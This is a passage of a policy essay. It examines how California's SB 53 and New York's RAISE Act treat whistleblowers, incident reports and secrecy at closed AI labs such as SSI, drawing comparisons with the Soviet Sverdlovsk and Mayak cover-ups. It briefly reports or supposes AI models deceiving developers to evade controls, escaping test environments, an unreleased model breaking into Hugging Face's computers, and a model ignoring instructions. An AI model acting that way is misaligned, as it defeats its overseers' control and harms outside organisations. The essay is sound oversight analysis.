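SB 53 requires large developers to let safety staff report dangers anonymously inside the company and to update them monthly on what it has done in response. Developers must also tell officers and directors about these reports at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone a report accuses. These rules don't apply to a company whose revenue is below the law's threshold. Even if they did, anonymity would be hard to preserve in a lab of 50 people.

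The act's ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It also may not use a contract to prevent such a report. If the employee shows in court that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

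However, the act protects only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who trains models and happens to discover a danger may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of the law, but a dangerous accident isn't necessarily illegal.

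The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that New York's act has no whistleblower protections of this kind. Which state's law covers the staff of a closed lab could therefore matter more to them than the reporting deadline.

### Warning people at risk

In both states, if a developer discovers that a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

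The definition of a critical safety incident makes this rule weaker than it sounds. It covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if this results in death or bodily injury
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage
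- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. Read literally, the 24-hour rule therefore does not require a company to warn anyone about stolen weights or an escaped model until someone has been hurt. Under such a rule, the officers in Sverdlovsk who knew of the release on 3 April 1979 would not yet have had to report it, because the first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. A company would probably call the police sooner, and a court might read the rule more broadly, but the drafters could easily have covered incidents that are likely to cause injury.

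Other AI labs may also be at risk, since they train similar systems in similar ways. Neither act sets up a way to warn them. California may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, and New York may share them with other government bodies. If SSI discovered a flaw in a common method of containing models, nobody would have to tell OpenAI. Aviation and nuclear operators address this problem with alerts that leave out names and with confidential reports between companies.

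### Telling the state, and telling the public

For incidents that are not emergencies, California gives a developer 15 days after discovery to report to its Office of Emergency Services. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. New York's reports will go to a new office in its Department of Financial Services.

How a reporting law defines an incident matters more than the deadline it sets for reporting one. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. An unreleased model attacked another organisation's computers, but no deaths or injuries have been reported. Scott Wiener, the legislator behind SB 53, called this gap in the law a mistake.

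The same gap exists for stolen weights. If someone copied all of SSI's weights, neither state's law would require SSI to report the theft unless it led to serious harm. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice promise to report the theft of a model's weights within five days, whether or not anyone has come to harm. But the code is for companies that place models on the European market.

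The public would learn even less, because California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. California's emergency office must produce an anonymised summary each year from January 2027, and New York's office must do so from January 2028. There are so few frontier developers that even an anonymised summary might reveal which one had the accident, and this may tempt officials to leave out useful details.

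SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. A company that gave a false cause for an accident, as Soviet officials did when they blamed infected meat for the Sverdlovsk outbreak, would probably break this rule. It might not break the rule by staying silent, as officials long did about Mayak. Only large developers can be fined for violations.

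### Outsiders inside the larger labs

In the autumn of 2026, two of SSI's biggest rivals went further than these laws require. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, much the same access as employees. It compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

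OpenAI followed in mid-November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Embedded evaluators can find unreported accidents within what they have permission to examine, while keeping the company's secrets. But both companies chose their own evaluators and negotiated the terms. SB 53 only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. In nuclear power, a regulator with legal powers backs confidential peer reviews.

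No comparable arrangement at SSI is publicly known. The closest is Nvidia's review of its research. 余 writes that Nvidia had "rare access" to this closely guarded work before it invested, and apparently concluded that SSI had made important progress. Nvidia was presumably judging the research as an investment rather than looking for accidents.

A dispute at OpenAI shows that sharing safety information with outsiders can be hard even when a company works with them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said its investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking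 out".

The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way the company communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company needs to control sensitive information, and a researcher who shares it carelessly could do damage. But staff who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator will probably share less. SB 53 would not resolve their uncertainty, because its list of protected recipients does not include private evaluators such as METR. An agreed scope for embedded evaluators could help if it also specified what staff may discuss.

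OpenAI also deserves some credit for publishing its findings on Astra less than a month later. The report was embarrassing, but other labs can now check their own models for the same problem. OpenAI sells access to its models, so customers might eventually have found something similar. A closed lab with the same problem would have had no customers to find it, and so one less reason to publish.

### Where the Soviet comparison fails

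The Soviet state could punish people who talked about Mayak or Compound 19, but SSI cannot imprison anyone. Its employees don't live in a closed city, and they can hire lawyers or leave for a rival, as Gross did in 2025 when he joined Meta. A newspaper that learned of an accident could print the story.

Even people who are free to leave may not reveal what they know. Mayak's secret held even after thousands of people had left the closed city. Former employees of an AI company may keep quiet because of a confidentiality agreement, shares in the company or loyalty to their old colleagues. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop safety staff from going to the authorities but does not mention contracts that stop them from talking to journalists.

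SSI also has investors, who could sue if it lied to them about a serious accident, and a court could then order it to hand over internal documents. Nobody could sue the Ministry of Medium Machine Building. However, investors with $8 billion in the company may prefer to hear bad news privately, and they have no duty to pass it on to anyone in danger.

SSI also has less motive to hide an accident than Compound 19 had. Building a superintelligence in private is legal, so an honest account would not reveal an illegal program, as it might have in Sverdlovsk. In this respect SSI is closer to Mayak, though the truth could still embarrass SSI or help its rivals.

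A closed lab that worked for the American military would be more like the Soviet weapons programs. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. If the work were classified, employees who talked about an accident could face prosecution.

An AI lab may be harder to investigate than either Soviet site because an accident there might leave no physical evidence like the contaminated lakes that ecologists wrote about or the sheep that died downwind. If a model ignored its instructions for a week inside SSI, the only evidence might be files on the company's own computers, which the company could delete during routine cleanup.

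The break-in at Hugging Face is a partial exception, because a model that gets into someone else's computers can leave traces there. Outsiders therefore have some chance of detecting an accident that spreads beyond the lab, but almost none of detecting a near miss that stays inside, and near misses are often the easiest chance to fix a problem. Perhaps a handful of SSI's 50 employees would know about an internal incident, whereas tens of thousands of people helped to clean up after the Mayak explosion.

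### The case for secrecy

SSI has good reasons to keep much of its work secret. A rival or hostile government that copied the weights of a very capable model would have the model without paying to build it, and could remove its safeguards. A detailed account of how a model escaped from a test might help someone repeat the escape. Some model output would be dangerous to publish even as an example. Secrecy also protects research ideas, which are most of what a small company owns.

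There are two arguments for releasing nothing. Criminals cannot misuse a model they have no access to, and a lab without a launch date has less reason to cut its tests short. SSI makes the second argument, saying that its business model insulates safety from short-term commercial pressure.

Having no customers does not guarantee that a lab will put safety first. Mayak had none either, but its managers still seem to have put production before safety. SSI can also come under pressure from its investors and from the wish to reach superintelligence before anyone else.

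Confidential reporting addresses much of the concern about theft and dangerous knowledge. A report under SB 53 needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use. The company does not have to hand over weights or explain its research. The emergency office must also limit access to reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know. California's legislators kept the reports from the public because, they said, releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

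This compromise has drawbacks. An office that collected accident reports from every leading lab would attract spies. A description vague enough to be useless to a spy may also be too vague to help another lab find the same fault. And if a model were attacking hospitals' computers, the hospitals would need to know at once, whatever the developer wanted to keep secret.

### Proposals for closing the gaps

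The easiest gap to fix is the revenue threshold. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, so that "large frontier developer" covers those that are well resourced. SSI, which has raised $8 billion, is well resourced in any ordinary sense. If the test also counted money raised or spent on computing, SSI might have to publish a safety framework and submit risk summaries every three months, and it could face fines.

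One objection is that such rules would burden small companies. The legislature said it wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, and a company of 50 people has less time for paperwork than one of thousands. This is a fair reason to exempt a start-up with a few million dollars, but SSI can afford to pay someone to write four summaries a year. A better objection is that outsiders may struggle to check the figures. Nvidia and SSI did not disclose the size of their deal, and only SSI and perhaps its suppliers know how much computing power SSI uses.

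Pressure is also growing for a wider law. In August 2026 OpenAI asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On 18 November the Governor of California announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). For a closed lab, the most useful change would be requiring companies to report stolen weights and escapes from test environments before anyone has been hurt.

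Broad reporting duties can be hard to follow. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the legislature later brought it closer to California's law. Companies unsure what counts as an incident may send regulators many trivial reports or none. But theft of model weights and escape from a test environment are fairly specific events, so a law could name them without requiring companies to report every odd result.

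In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes rules that would reach much further into a lab. His five-part plan (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #197*) calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside labs, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The last two measures would apply during development, so a company could not avoid them by releasing nothing.

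David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves, according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge has some force for SSI. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, while a lab of 50 people would have to open its most valuable research to outsiders who may also work inside its rivals, as METR does at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Strict confidentiality rules would reduce the risk of leaks but not remove it.

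If a government can stop a training run, a lab could also have more reason to hide an accident, much as the Biological Weapons Convention gave Moscow more reason to hide the one at Sverdlovsk. Evaluators inside the lab therefore matter more, because a company would find it harder to mislead people who can read its records and question its staff.
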